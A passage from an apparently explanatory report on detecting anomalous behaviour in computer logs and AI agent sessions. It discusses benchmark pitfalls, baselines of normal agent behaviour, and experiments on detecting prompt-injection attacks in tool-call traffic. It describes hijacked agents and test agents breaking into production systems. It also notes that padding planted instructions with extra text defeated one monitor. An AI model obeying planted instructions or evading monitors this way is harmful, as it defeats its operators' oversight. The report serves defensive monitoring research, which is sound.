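The differences between the better detectors are small. Averaged over budgets from 25 to 1,000, recall was 89% for the best network and 87% for isolation forest. Each of the 20 user-days accounts for 5 percentage points of recall, so the 2-point gap is less than one user-day. The user-days also come from at most five scenarios, which makes them weaker evidence than 20 separate cases.

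Two plausible changes did not improve detection. A network with a memory of earlier days did no better than one that processed each day separately. When Tuor and colleagues added each employee's role, department and supervisor, average recall fell from 89% to 81%, even though peer data is the usual remedy for a short history. They suspect that the simulated data are too simple for such context to matter. The test therefore can't show whether peer data would help with real employees, let alone agents.

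In 2018, Tuor and other co-authors moved from daily counts to single log lines in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection*. They treated each line as a sentence and trained a small language model to predict it piece by piece. Less predictable lines get higher anomaly scores. Because the model works on the log lines themselves, nobody has to design counts by hand. They tested it on the Los Alamos login records, which include attacks that a security team staged on a real network.

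The best model had an AUROC of 0.98 on single lines, which means that in a log of a million lines, about 20,000 harmless lines would rank above an attack line on average.

### No overall winner

*ADBench*, a 2022 paper by Songqiao Han and colleagues, compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets, mostly tables rather than logs. None of the 14 unsupervised detectors was significantly better than the others across the datasets. The best detector depended on the kind of anomaly. Measuring the distance to the nearest neighbours worked best for points far from everything else, while comparing local densities worked best for points slightly out of line with their immediate neighbours. A team that doesn't know what its harmful sessions look like can't tell in advance which of these methods will work better.

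The same study found that labels for 1% of the anomalies let most partly supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one. A few confirmed cases may therefore improve detection more than a better algorithm would. However, a detector that learns from reviewers' verdicts can end up finding more of the same kind of case, as happened with ledger entries.

Nyyssölä and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for logs. They tested isolation forest and three simpler detectors on seven log datasets, preparing the data in different ways, for a total of 672 set-ups. One of the simpler detectors scores a message by the average surprisal of its words. Mean F1 varied more between datasets than with any other factor they studied, from 0.276 on the hardest to 0.884 on the easiest. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the labels to find the best threshold. They advise looking at what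 has worked on similar logs. For speed, they recommend splitting messages into words and avoiding isolation forest.

Averaging surprisal over an agent's session can hide one harmful action if the session is long. If 19 words score 2 bits each and one scores 12, the average is 2.5 bits. In a session of 200 words, the same odd word raises the average only from 2 to 2.05. Adding up the bits instead puts long sessions at the top of the ranking whether they are harmful or not.

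Removing anomalies from the training logs raised the mean F1 from 0.557 to 0.653. One of the four detectors only counts words that are absent from the training data, and without this filtering its AUROC was often exactly 0.5, no better than chance. A company that builds a baseline from last month's agent sessions can't filter out harmful sessions it hasn't found, so the F1 of 0.557 is closer to its situation.

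### Easy anomalies and familiar patterns

HDFS, BGL (a log from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer) and a few other datasets became the standard tests for sequence models. Max Landauer and colleagues examined six such datasets in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2023) and found that most of the anomalies are not really changes in the order of events, and that simple techniques reach high detection rates. On HDFS, even session length is a good detector. A neural network's high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything about sequences.

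In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022), Van-Hoang Le and Hongyu Zhang re-tested several deep-learning models and found that the scores depend heavily on how one selects the training data, groups log lines into sequences and handles wrong labels. Grouping alone can make anomalies that are rare among log lines common among sequences, as it did in two of their supercomputer logs.

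| Log | Grouping and split | Sequences in test | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | one hour, random | 172 | 71 (41%) |
| Spirit | one hour, by time | 235 | 192 (82%) |
| Spirit | 100 lines, by time | 10,000 | 346 (3.5%) |
| Thunderbird | one hour, by time | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Thunderbird | 100 lines, by time | 19,919 | 27 (0.1%) |

A program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.90 on Spirit's hourly sequences, split by time, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 100%. On the 100-line sequences, its F1 is 0.07. Any paper that reports an F1 of 0.90 on such data should therefore also report the F1 from flagging everything.

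Wrong labels matter because models like DeepLog train on sessions labeled normal. If a few of those sessions are attacks, the network learns to predict their log entries. When a similar attack happens later, its entries will be among the network's top predictions, so the model won't flag them.

Researchers still disagree about how to split the data. A random split lets a detector train on events from after the test period, and it also avoids the problem of events that nobody has seen before. *Try with Simpler* (2023) therefore splits its logs by time. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured how large the effect can be by running the same six detectors under easy and hard conditions. These detectors are supervised, so the results don't carry over directly to unsupervised ones, but the benchmarks are the same.

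The HDFS sessions contain only 589 distinct patterns of event counts. Under a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions have the same counts as some training session, so a detector can score well by memorizing the training patterns. In the hard condition for HDFS, the test sessions had only patterns absent from training. For BGL, the detectors were trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest. The measure is average precision, the mean of the precision at each true anomaly in the queue. A perfect queue scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of anomalies, which is 0.10 for the later part of BGL.

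| Detector | HDFS, random split | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random split | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Event counts, boosted trees | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Event order, neural network | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Word meanings, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

All four methods look nearly perfect on HDFS under the random split. Their scores drop sharply in the hard conditions, and their ranking changes. The simplest method is best on new HDFS patterns, while the one that uses word meanings is best on the later part of BGL. A single split by time can also be misleading. When Xiao and colleagues tested the boosted trees with event counts on an earlier part of BGL, average precision was 0.902.

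Studies disagree on whether random train-test splits inflate the scores of unsupervised detectors. Le and Zhang found that they did for some models that train only on normal data, but not for supervised models. Nyyssölä and colleagues found that random splits inflated a supervised model's scores but not those of their four unsupervised detectors. Large differences between the detectors may explain the disagreement. A neural network that predicts sequences gains from seeing more varied normal behaviour, while a table of word frequencies may change little whichever part of the log it is built from. A team with agent logs can avoid the problem by always testing on a later period than it trained on, which is also how it will use the detector.

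### Language models that read logs

Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models to detect anomalies in logs. A language model can recognise that "connection refused" and "could not reach host" mean similar things, which helps when new software uses different wording in its messages. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on the subject. Some systems prompt the model directly to classify whether a stretch of log looks abnormal. Others retrieve the most similar normal stretches and assess how far the new one departs from them, which gives a reviewer examples for comparison.

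The review doesn't name a best method because the papers use different datasets, groupings, labels and prompts, so their scores aren't comparable. It does find a common practical design, in which a small model screens the log and a language model explains or checks the suspicious parts. One system trains an isolation forest to screen the log, then uses language-model agents to look for the cause of the anomalies. In this design, the language model never reads a session that the small model doesn't flag.

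The explanations could still save work, because one that points to the relevant log lines lets an analyst dismiss a false alert faster. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes junior analysts who spend their days sorting alerts, most of them false, and burn out. But Ma and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation with little support in the log can mislead people. They also conclude that language models do not remove the ambiguity over what counts as an anomaly.

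The review relies on benchmarks that earlier work had questioned. About 50 of the roughly 70 anomaly-detection studies in its tables use HDFS or BGL, and nearly all report F1. Its search ended in November 2025, and many of the systems use older models such as BERT and GPT-3.5. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would read a log, and a high score on HDFS wouldn't show this either.

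Moving a detector to a new system remains hard. When Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on HDFS and used it to choose 5% of the BGL log for review, it caught 11% of the anomalies, compared with 5% for random reading. This rose to 16% when they also used BGL's unlabeled message texts to prepare the classifier's word representations. The classifier used simple word vectors, and a large language model might do better. Still, a company should not expect a detector trained on another company's logs to work well without testing it on its own logs.

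### From server logs to agent logs

Unlike the ledger and hospital studies, benchmarks make comparisons repeatable. If two detectors rank the same sessions, split by time, and one catches twice as many anomalies in its top 100, other researchers can check the result. Benchmarks also make it easy to reject detectors. One that can't beat ranking sessions by length on HDFS is unlikely to find subtle misconduct in an agent's log.

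It is much harder to infer from a good benchmark score that a detector will do well on agents. The labels in HDFS mark failures and those in BGL mark system alerts, so a good score on either means that the detector finds faults. A harmful agent session may contain no faults. In record 2, the thief's account number went into the supplier file without an error. CERT and Los Alamos do contain misconduct and attacks, but people planned these as test cases, and real thieves have more reason to make their actions look ordinary.

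Anomalies are also far more common in many benchmarks than harm should be among agents. In one dataset that Nyyssölä and colleagues used, 43 of the 54 sequences are anomalous, and in Spirit, two thirds of the raw log lines are. The researchers ask whether such common messages should count as anomalies. In the earlier example of a company, 2 of 20,000 sessions were bad, a rate of 0.01%.

The larger difference is regularity: a file system runs the same code for every block of data, while an agent may solve the same task in a different way each time. A team can measure this in its own log with Good–Turing estimation. In HDFS, 0.04% of sessions have a pattern of event counts that no other session shares, so about 0.04% of new sessions should have a new pattern. Under Xiao and colleagues' random split, the actual figure was 0.05%. In BGL, the estimate is 11.1% and the actual figure was 11.6%.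 If 70% of an agent's sessions have a unique pattern of tool counts, about 70% of its future sessions will look new by this measure, and flagging sessions for novelty alone won't shorten the review queue much.

Software updates make detection harder. In one dataset, 104 of the 303 message types in version 3 of the Hadoop software were absent from version 2. A new model version could change an agent's behaviour just as much without changing any tool names. *LLM meets ML* (2024) leaves out BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird because it considers their logs too stable to test how detectors cope with change, but even in BGL, 1,222 of the 2,746 message types first appear in the last 30% of the log. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson warned in 2010 that real network traffic is too varied for a detector to learn what is normal, and their warning applies even more strongly to an agent that can choose its own next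 step.

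## What can count as normal when permitted actions are not fixed

Researchers had spent two decades building anomaly detectors for computer networks, often with excellent test results, but few network operators used them. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, tried to explain why without running a new experiment. They looked for differences between intrusion detection and tasks at which machine learning was already succeeding, such as product recommendation and spam filtering.

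A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and assigns each new message to the group it resembles more. An anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and treats everything else as suspect. That works in a closed world, where the training data cover every kind of legitimate activity, but people keep finding new legitimate uses for real networks. Sommer and Paxson conclude that machine learning is much better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new, as anomaly detection requires.

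Network traffic also varies a great deal, and its volume, connection lengths and mix of applications can all change within hours or even seconds. Agent sessions vary at least as much, but a log can contain the cause of much of that variation. A network monitor seldom records why a computer opened a connection, whereas an agent usually starts from a written request. Eighteen contact searches are normal if B. Ito asked for the phone numbers of everyone on a trade-fair list, but odd if D. Mora asked for one number. A detector that has the request can distinguish the two cases, so variability is a weaker objection for agents whose logs include the task.

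Errors in intrusion detection do more harm than a bad book recommendation, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be far worse. The same is true when monitoring agents. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, just over half of the security professionals surveyed by Abnormal AI said they typically needed at least four hours from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repairs. At four hours each, the five or six sessions a day that get through the two-stage system described earlier would keep about three people busy. Most of those sessions are harmless and should take less time, but two minutes per session is enough only for a first reading.

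Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between "unusual" and "malicious". A detector reports a deviation, and the operator has to work out what it means. The meaning depends on local policy, since traffic that is fine at a university may be banned in a company. With agents, it can also change from one session to the next. Deleting a folder is right if C. Lund asked the agent to delete it and wrong if Lund asked for a backup, even though the agent, the tool and the folder are the same.

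Their observation that few operators use anomaly detection is out of date. In Abnormal AI's survey, more than 81% of respondents said their organisations rely on it to a major or extensive degree. But wide use doesn't prove that it works, and it doesn't solve the closed-world problem.

### One tool, any number of actions

An agent that has only search_contacts and update_supplier can do only what those two functions allow. Many agents have a shell, which runs any command on the computer, or a tool that runs any program the agent writes. Either one is a single entry in the tool list but allows an unlimited set of actions. With 100 commands, there are a million ordered sequences of three, even without counting different file names or options.

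For a shell, a baseline is more useful if it describes commands by their effects, such as which files they changed, which programs they started and which computers they contacted. The tool's name and the full command line don't make useful baselines, because the name never changes and nearly every line is new. Grouping by effect reduces thousands of different scripts to a manageable number of categories. But the agent's own log may contain only the command, so this approach also needs a recorder in the operating system.

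Switching an agent to a new model or changing the standing instructions in its prompt can suddenly make its sessions look unusual, even if the new behaviour is harmless. If 1% of the company's 20,000 daily sessions usually exceed the alarm threshold and 30% do after such an update, the daily review queue grows from 200 sessions to 6,000.

Some agents don't run long enough to build up a history. Help Net Security describes an example from a software company's security chief, in which AI activity on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a program can create and delete) lasted 30 seconds. A security team may see the network traffic from such an agent and still be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. The team can only use the history of similar agents, and to do that it must first know what kind of agent it was.

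Other agents act with a person's permissions. Trellix, another security vendor, surveyed 600 security chiefs, and 78% counted AI agents and machine identities as part of insider risk, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Suppose A. Rao opens about 20 customer files a day, and an agent using Rao's account opens 300. If the log records only Rao's name, the detector will at first raise alarms about the agent's ordinary work. After it learns the new level, it will accept 300 files a day from anyone who uses the account, including Rao. The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and log both names. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, notes that many agents instead run on shared credentials or inherited permissions, often with no clear owner.

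### Five standards of normal

The oldest standard is a list of permitted actions. It works well for the company's invoice agent, which has a few narrow tools and a job that never changes. If that agent tries to restart a server, a program can block the attempt without calculating any probability. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the consultancy Optiv recommends that when an agent tries to leave its scope, the company should stop it or require a decision on whether to allow the action. The list fails once it includes a shell, because a shell can do almost anything.

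Lists also go out of date. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports a survey of IT and security leaders in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum. Among the majority who restrict agents' outside connections over MCP to an approved list, 49% had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it. Cequence sells protection for agents, so it benefits from such findings, but the first two figures come from the same respondents, which makes the gap between them hard to dismiss.

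The agent's own past behavior is a good standard for an agent that backs up the same folders every night. If it starts reading customer files, that is worth checking even if its permissions allow it. The standard is of little use for an agent that is new, has a new model, or seldom repeats its tasks. Bad habits also count as normal under this standard, so record 4 is normal because office-agent restarts test servers every day without a ticket.

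An agent with no history can be compared with its peers. If 200 copies of a support agent run on the same instructions and one of them opens the payroll, the other 199 provide the comparison. If the group also includes agents at other companies, differences between the companies may hide the unusual behavior. MSSP Alert, a trade publication for firms that monitor security for many customers, warns that each customer's agents behave differently and that generic thresholds create noise.

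An agent's stated task can explain actions that records of past sessions can't. If D. Mora asks an agent for a phone number, the agent has no reason to open the payroll, however often other sessions do. This standard is weaker for broader tasks, since "Get the accounts ready for the auditors" could justify opening nearly any financial file. Someone also has to judge whether each action fits the task. A language model can do this cheaply, but if it reads the same forged email as the agent, the email may mislead it too.

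A recorded reason is narrower than a task because it justifies one action. It might be a ticket for a restart, an approval for a payment, or, in the hospital audits described earlier, an appointment that connects a doctor to a patient. This standard catches the restart in record 4. It fails if the real reason was a phone call that nobody wrote down, or if the agent can write the reason itself, for example by opening its own tickets.

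The five standards give different verdicts on three records from the invented log.

| Standard | Record 2: new bank account (theft) | Record 3: old price list (harmless) | Record 4: restart without a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | passes | passes | passes, unless the list includes the ticket rule |
| Agent's own past | passes | flagged | passes |
| Peers | passes | flagged, if no similar agent converts such files | passes, if similar agents restart test servers |
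| Stated task | passes | passes | depends on C. Lund's request |
| Recorded reason | flagged, if an outsider's email is not reason enough | passes | flagged |

The company can detect the theft only from the recorded reason, and only if it has decided that an outsider's email is not enough to justify a new bank account. Someone who knows how supplier fraud works has to make that decision. More log data wouldn't replace that judgment, because the theft is ordinary by every statistical measure in the table.

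### Watching outcomes whatever the baseline

A company that knows some of the harms it fears can watch for them directly. For networks, Sommer and Paxson similarly recommended choosing a narrow target and understanding the threat before choosing a detector. This approach is particularly useful for agents with a shell, which can read a password file with any of thousands of commands or with a script they have just written. In each case the operating system has to open the file, so a rule about opening it applies whichever command the agent used and however often the agent has used it before.

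Elastic, which sells security monitoring, recommends this approach in a guide it published after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. The guide lists four outcomes to watch. The harmless causes in the table below are illustrative and do not come from Elastic.

| Outcome | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|
| A service that processes data or web requests starts a shell, a downloader or a decoder | a maintenance script |
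| A process collects passwords or access keys | a software release that has to log in to a server |
| Someone uses those keys in an unusual way, for example to search for more secrets | an engineer testing a new system |
| A newly created program, or one linked to an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination | research on the web |

Elastic has ready-made rules for these outcomes, with names such as "GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files" and "GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain". Another, "Persistence via GenAI Tool", covers arranging for a program to survive a restart or to start again later. Elastic advises customers to keep the rules for all four kinds of outcome on even when an approved agent started the activity. Customers can adjust rules about noisier steps, such as repeated software installation on machines that build software, to suit the machine's role.

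These rules still need some baseline. A destination is unusual only compared with the usual ones, and an agent that researches suppliers on the web visits new sites all day. Rules without any baseline can also produce many false alarms. If 2% of the company's 20,000 daily sessions read access keys for legitimate reasons, a rule that flags every session that reads a key produces 400 false alarms a day. A recorded reason can shorten this list. If a program can match 95% of those sessions to an approved software release, 20 remain for a person to read.

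The main drawback of an outcome rule is that it finds only harms that someone has already identified. The theft in record 2 involves no password, no unusual destination and no persistence, so none of Elastic's rules would flag it. The company could write its own rule requiring an employee to phone the supplier after every change of bank account. Office-agent makes about 25 such changes a week, so at ten minutes each the calls would take just over four hours. The rule would catch the theft however normal the record looks, but a company that had never heard of this kind of fraud wouldn't have written it.

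A rule can catch some unforeseen harms if it covers an earlier step they depend on. Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ, also quoted by IT Brew, points out that an attacker often can't reach later goals without first achieving an earlier one, such as persistence or higher privileges. Such rules help most with break-ins and much less when the agent already has all the access it needs to do damage, as office-agent does.

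Elastic states that its rules don't cover everything the agents in the July intrusion tried, or agents built to evade the rules. To demonstrate its tool for grouping related alerts, Elastic replayed the intrusion with mock data based on public reports. Such a replay can show that the alerts fit together into one attack, but not how many alerts the same rules would raise in a month of ordinary agent work. A team can keep the rules on only if it can handle that number of alerts.

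### How long a baseline takes to learn

To detect harms that nobody has named, a team still needs a baseline of normal behavior. Amazon Web Services' guide *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. The data should include how often the agent chooses each tool, hands a problem to a person, and completes its tasks, as well as how many reasoning steps it takes. The guide offers no experiment to support the two-to-four-week period, which is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

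Four weeks gives office-agent a history of 4,000 calls, which is plenty for its common actions but can miss rare legitimate ones. A task done once a quarter has about a 31% chance of falling within a given four-week period, and about a 15% chance for two weeks. If the period misses it, its first appearance will look like an anomaly. Human users pose the same problem. Help Net Security quotes a healthcare security leader whose authorised users may log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year.

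Frequent updates leave less time with a settled baseline. If the developers change office-agent's model or prompt every six weeks and it takes four weeks to learn each version's normal behavior, the company has a settled baseline only a third of the time. It could shorten the gap by running the new version on recorded tasks before release. But recorded tasks are more regular than live work, and Mahoney and Chan's comparison of simulated and real network traffic shows that a baseline built from overly regular data can badly underestimate variety.

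AWS also advises updating the baseline continually, because normal behaviour changes as people use an agent more. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends a rolling window, which drops old data as new data arrive. The window should be weekly for agents that the developers are still changing, and monthly or longer for stable ones. A shorter window adapts to changes faster but contains less data. With one week of office-agent's calls instead of four, the worst-case typical error of the Good–Turing estimate rises from about 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

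A detector with a rolling window can also miss a slow change, because its baseline moves with the change. Suppose an agent opens 200 customer files in its first week and 10% more in each week that follows. The detector raises an alarm when a week's count is at least 50% above the average of the previous four. With steady growth of 10%, each week is only 26% above that average, so the detector never raises an alarm. Half a year later, the agent is opening almost 2,400 files a week. A detector that kept the first week as its baseline would raise an alarm after five weeks and every week from then on, whether the business was growing or the agent had begun to open files it didn't need.

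Dividing the count by the number of sessions removes growth that comes only from more work. For the remaining growth, a team can keep a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow changes, and renew the fixed one only after a person has looked into the difference. In this example, that means one review every five weeks instead of an alarm every week. If the reviewer approves every increase without finding its cause, the fixed baseline rises with the count just as the rolling one does, only more slowly.

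AWS's advice to compare anomalies with changes of model and configuration makes these reviews easier. If files per session doubled on the day version 4.3 went live, the update is the most likely cause, and the reviewer can test that. A rise that matches no update, new customer or new kind of task deserves more attention. A change with a known cause can still be unsafe, because a new model can introduce harmful behavior.

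### What security teams report

There is little public data on how well companies manage any of this. The most direct evidence is the *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*, which Abnormal AI published on 5 November 2026. According to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*, the report is based on a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

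In Abnormal AI's announcement, 46% of respondents said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. The headline is stronger, stating that nearly half of security teams say they can't tell what normal looks like. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) describes the same 46% as unable to establish safe baselines. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, a figure that may come from a different question.

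About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security, so coverage that mentions only the 46% leaves out the other end of the scale. Only about one in seven fall in between, which is strange for a skill that one would expect to vary by degrees. Some respondents may run a few agents with narrow jobs while others face hundreds with shell access. They may also disagree about what a baseline is. A team that has switched on a monitoring product may call itself very effective without having checked what the product misses.

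Other answers suggest the ratings are unreliable. IT Brew reports that 87% of security teams said behavioural baselining in general was mostly or comprehensively in operation. About 72% told Abnormal AI that they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, than from people. Yet 76.2% maintained baselines for people's sign-ins, and only about half did so for agents. These answers may be compatible, because a service account that runs the same backup every night is easier to predict than an employee. If so, "non-human" covers both the easiest and the hardest cases, and the 72% figure doesn't show how well prepared teams are for agents in particular.

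Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells behavioural baselines for users, applications and agents. The survey finds that customers lack such baselines and that 43% expect agents to receive their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. With 525 respondents, the 46% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the sample were random. The larger uncertainty comes from respondents grading their own organisations.

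Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack a proper inventory of their agents and deployed them before security controls were in place. She also thinks current detection tools lean towards human behaviour. She would start by finding every agent and giving each one an owner, who would define what is normal for it. This is sensible whichever product a company buys, because an owner can at least explain what an agent is for. The survey's respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider baselining. To tell whether the two in five who feel very effective have overcome these obstacles, we would need to know how many alarms their agents raised last month, how many of those were real, and how many harmful sessions turned up in a random sample of sessions that had raised no alarm.

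## Controlled experiments on agent sessions

Researchers who build their own test sessions know which ones are bad because they planted the attacks or faults. They can therefore calculate recall and false-positive rates that a company can only estimate. How far those rates apply to ordinary agent work depends on how the researchers made the bad sessions and how else those sessions differ from the good ones.

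### Tool calls with and without their text

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested whether a detector needs the content of tool calls or whether metadata is enough. The answer matters to any company that keeps OpenTelemetry's default settings, which record only metadata.

The main data come from RAS-Eval, a public benchmark of 80 tasks such as setting alarms, managing files and searching the web. Eight language models carried out the tasks normally over MCP, producing 605 benign sessions with at least one tool call. Another 3,797 sessions contain an attack. In 82% of these, the attacker altered both the arguments sent to a tool and the response it returned. In 11% the attacker altered only the response, and in 7% only the arguments.

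The detector represents each session as a graph in which every tool call is a node. It links consecutive calls, and it also links two calls when text from one call's response reappears in the other's arguments. The metadata version describes a call by its tool name, the length of the response, and a number computed from the arguments, so that identical arguments always get the same number. The content version uses sentence embeddings instead. A small language model converts the arguments and the response into 384 numbers each, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A graph neural network then combines each call's numbers with those of the calls linked to it and classifies the session as benign or attacked.

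With metadata, the AUROC was 0.640. With content, the same kind of network reached 0.891. (Another of Zavrak's tables credits the 0.640 to a different kind of graph network, which scored 0.917 with content, so the gain is 25 to 28 points either way.)

The best detectors did not use the graph. Zavrak took the average and maximum of the embeddings over all calls in a session and gave them to XGBoost and random forest, which both combine many decision trees. They scored 0.975 and 0.974. Even logistic regression, a much simpler method, matched the best graph network at 0.917. The useful information was evidently in the text, and the links between calls added little.

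Metadata can still help detect other kinds of attack. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change what a call contains rather than which tools the agent uses, which is the worst case for a metadata detector. An attack that makes the agent take extra actions should leave more traces in the metadata. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a detector on such attacks, using ten measures such as session length and the share of calls that write data. The detector had an AUROC of 0.830 without using tool names or text.

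However, much of that score came from the length of the tool responses, which the attacker can control. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the recall of a similar detector that also counted tool names fell from 77% to 3%.

Zavrak's content detectors also have weak spots. In one test run, the graph network caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding. The theft in record 2 of the invented log involves a similarly small difference, since one account number looks much like another.

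On a second benchmark, ATBench, the best AUROC was only 0.784. Its sessions typically have two or three calls, and many of its attacks are subtle. Recording content therefore does not by itself mean a company will reach an AUROC of 0.975 on its own logs.

The error rates on RAS-Eval are also too high for a busy company. XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacks but flagged 7.1% of benign sessions, which would mean about 1,400 false flags a day at a company with 20,000 sessions a day. Random forest caught 96.6% of attacks but flagged 19.1% of benign sessions.

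The benchmark also has six attacked sessions for every benign one, whereas real sessions are mostly benign. This inflates any measure that depends on precision. The best graph network had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.974, but a random ordering would score about 0.86.

The small test set also makes the false-positive rate imprecise. One fifth of 605 is about 120 benign test sessions, so 7.1% is roughly 9 false flags. With a single test this small, the true rate could be between about 4% and 14%. A company that needs a rate of 1 in 1,000 can't tell from 120 sessions whether a detector achieves it.

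### When the test repeats the training tasks

As with computer logs, a random split into training and test sets can inflate scores. When Zavrak used one, the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898, and the only change was that the same tasks now appeared in both sets.

The 0.640 comes from a stricter split, in which 70% of the tasks go to training, 10% to validation (which decides when training stops) and 20% to testing, with no task in more than one set. Under a random split, the detector can learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks. Suppose a task that sets an alarm accounts for 60 attacked sessions and 3 benign ones. A detector that recognises the alarm tool can guess "attacked" and will nearly always be right. The number computed from the arguments makes tasks easier to recognise, because it identifies repeats of exactly the same call.

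Content scores rose too, but by less, from 0.891 to 0.992. A team that used only random splits would have concluded that metadata works almost as well as content. It could then have chosen metadata to avoid the privacy risk of storing text, and ended up with a detector that does little better than guessing on new tasks.

The corrected figure is uncertain. Only 16 of the 80 tasks are in the test set, so the score depends heavily on which ones they are. The metadata AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.106 across three splits.

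Holding out tasks doesn't always matter this much. Abbasi and colleagues tried it on *AgentDrift* (2026), a synthetic dataset of 12,536 sessions from five fields, including banking and medicine. A detector that only counted tool names scored 0.777 on familiar tasks and 0.788 on new ones. All tasks within a field of AgentDrift share the same tools, so tool names reveal little about the task, whereas different tasks in RAS-Eval use different tools. A team testing its own detector therefore needs to find which features identify a task in its logs and hold those out.

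Studies still commonly split their data at random into training and test sets. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, trains its detectors on a random 80% of actions and tests them on the rest. If actions from one session are in both sets, a detector may score well by recognising the session rather than the anomaly.

### What else the text gives away

The attacked sessions in RAS-Eval all come from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the benign ones come from eight models. If glm-4-flash has a recognisable style, a detector could score well by identifying the model instead of the attack.

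The effect could be large. Suppose glm-4-flash produced one in eight of the benign sessions. A detector that recognised this model's sessions perfectly, but had no information about attacks, would rank every attacked session above seven eighths of the benign ones and tie it with the rest. The detector's AUROC would be about 0.94, higher than any of Zavrak's graph networks achieved under the main test.

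Zavrak checked for this by training a classifier to identify benign glm-4-flash sessions by their metadata. It scored 0.41, worse than guessing, so metadata doesn't seem to reveal the model. But the strong detectors use text, which Zavrak acknowledges could still reveal it. The cleanest test would compare benign and attacked sessions from glm-4-flash alone, but there are too few benign ones.

The recall figures are some evidence that the graph network did more than recognise glm-4-flash. It caught 87% of one kind of attack and 37% of another, but if it had only recognised the model, it should have caught all kinds about equally often. Model identity may still account for part of the score.

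Abbasi and colleagues found shortcuts of this sort in two other datasets. In *AgentDrift*, a detector that weighs only which words occur reached an AUROC of 0.999. One of its strongest clues was the word "2026", which appears in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. Removing all digits hardly changed the score, because the templates for benign and attacked sessions differ in many other words.

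In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in tool results, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the sessions where the agent obeyed them and in none of the benign ones. The phrases also appear in 94.7% of the sessions where the attack failed. A detector that looks for them can therefore detect an attempted attack but not whether it succeeded.

The researchers then trained detectors on *AgentDrift* and tested them on AgentDojo. All of them scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The word-based detector, which was nearly perfect on *AgentDrift*, scored 0.520 on AgentDojo. It scored 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the low scores came from the detectors learning how *AgentDrift* was written, not from AgentDojo being inherently hard.

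AlignmentCheck, a monitor in Meta's LlamaFirewall, did much better without training on either dataset. It prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. The prompt includes the user's request and the agent's calls but not the tool results, so the model can't detect an attack directly from planted phrases. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck scored 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It applies the stated-task standard from the previous section, and these results are the strongest evidence so far that the standard carries over to new kinds of session.

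A text detector's performance can also depend on the other party to the conversation. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector on simulated customer-service sessions in which a language model played the customer. When they replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the customer and kept the agent and its decoding settings the same, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547.

### Too many attacks in the training data

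Zavrak's main detectors learn from labelled attacks, so their scores are only indirect evidence of how well sessions can be ranked without labels. They also need many labels. In a separate test, the graph network scored 0.800 with 10% of the training labels and 0.944 with all of them. In RAS-Eval, that 10% includes about 300 attacks, probably more than most companies have identified.

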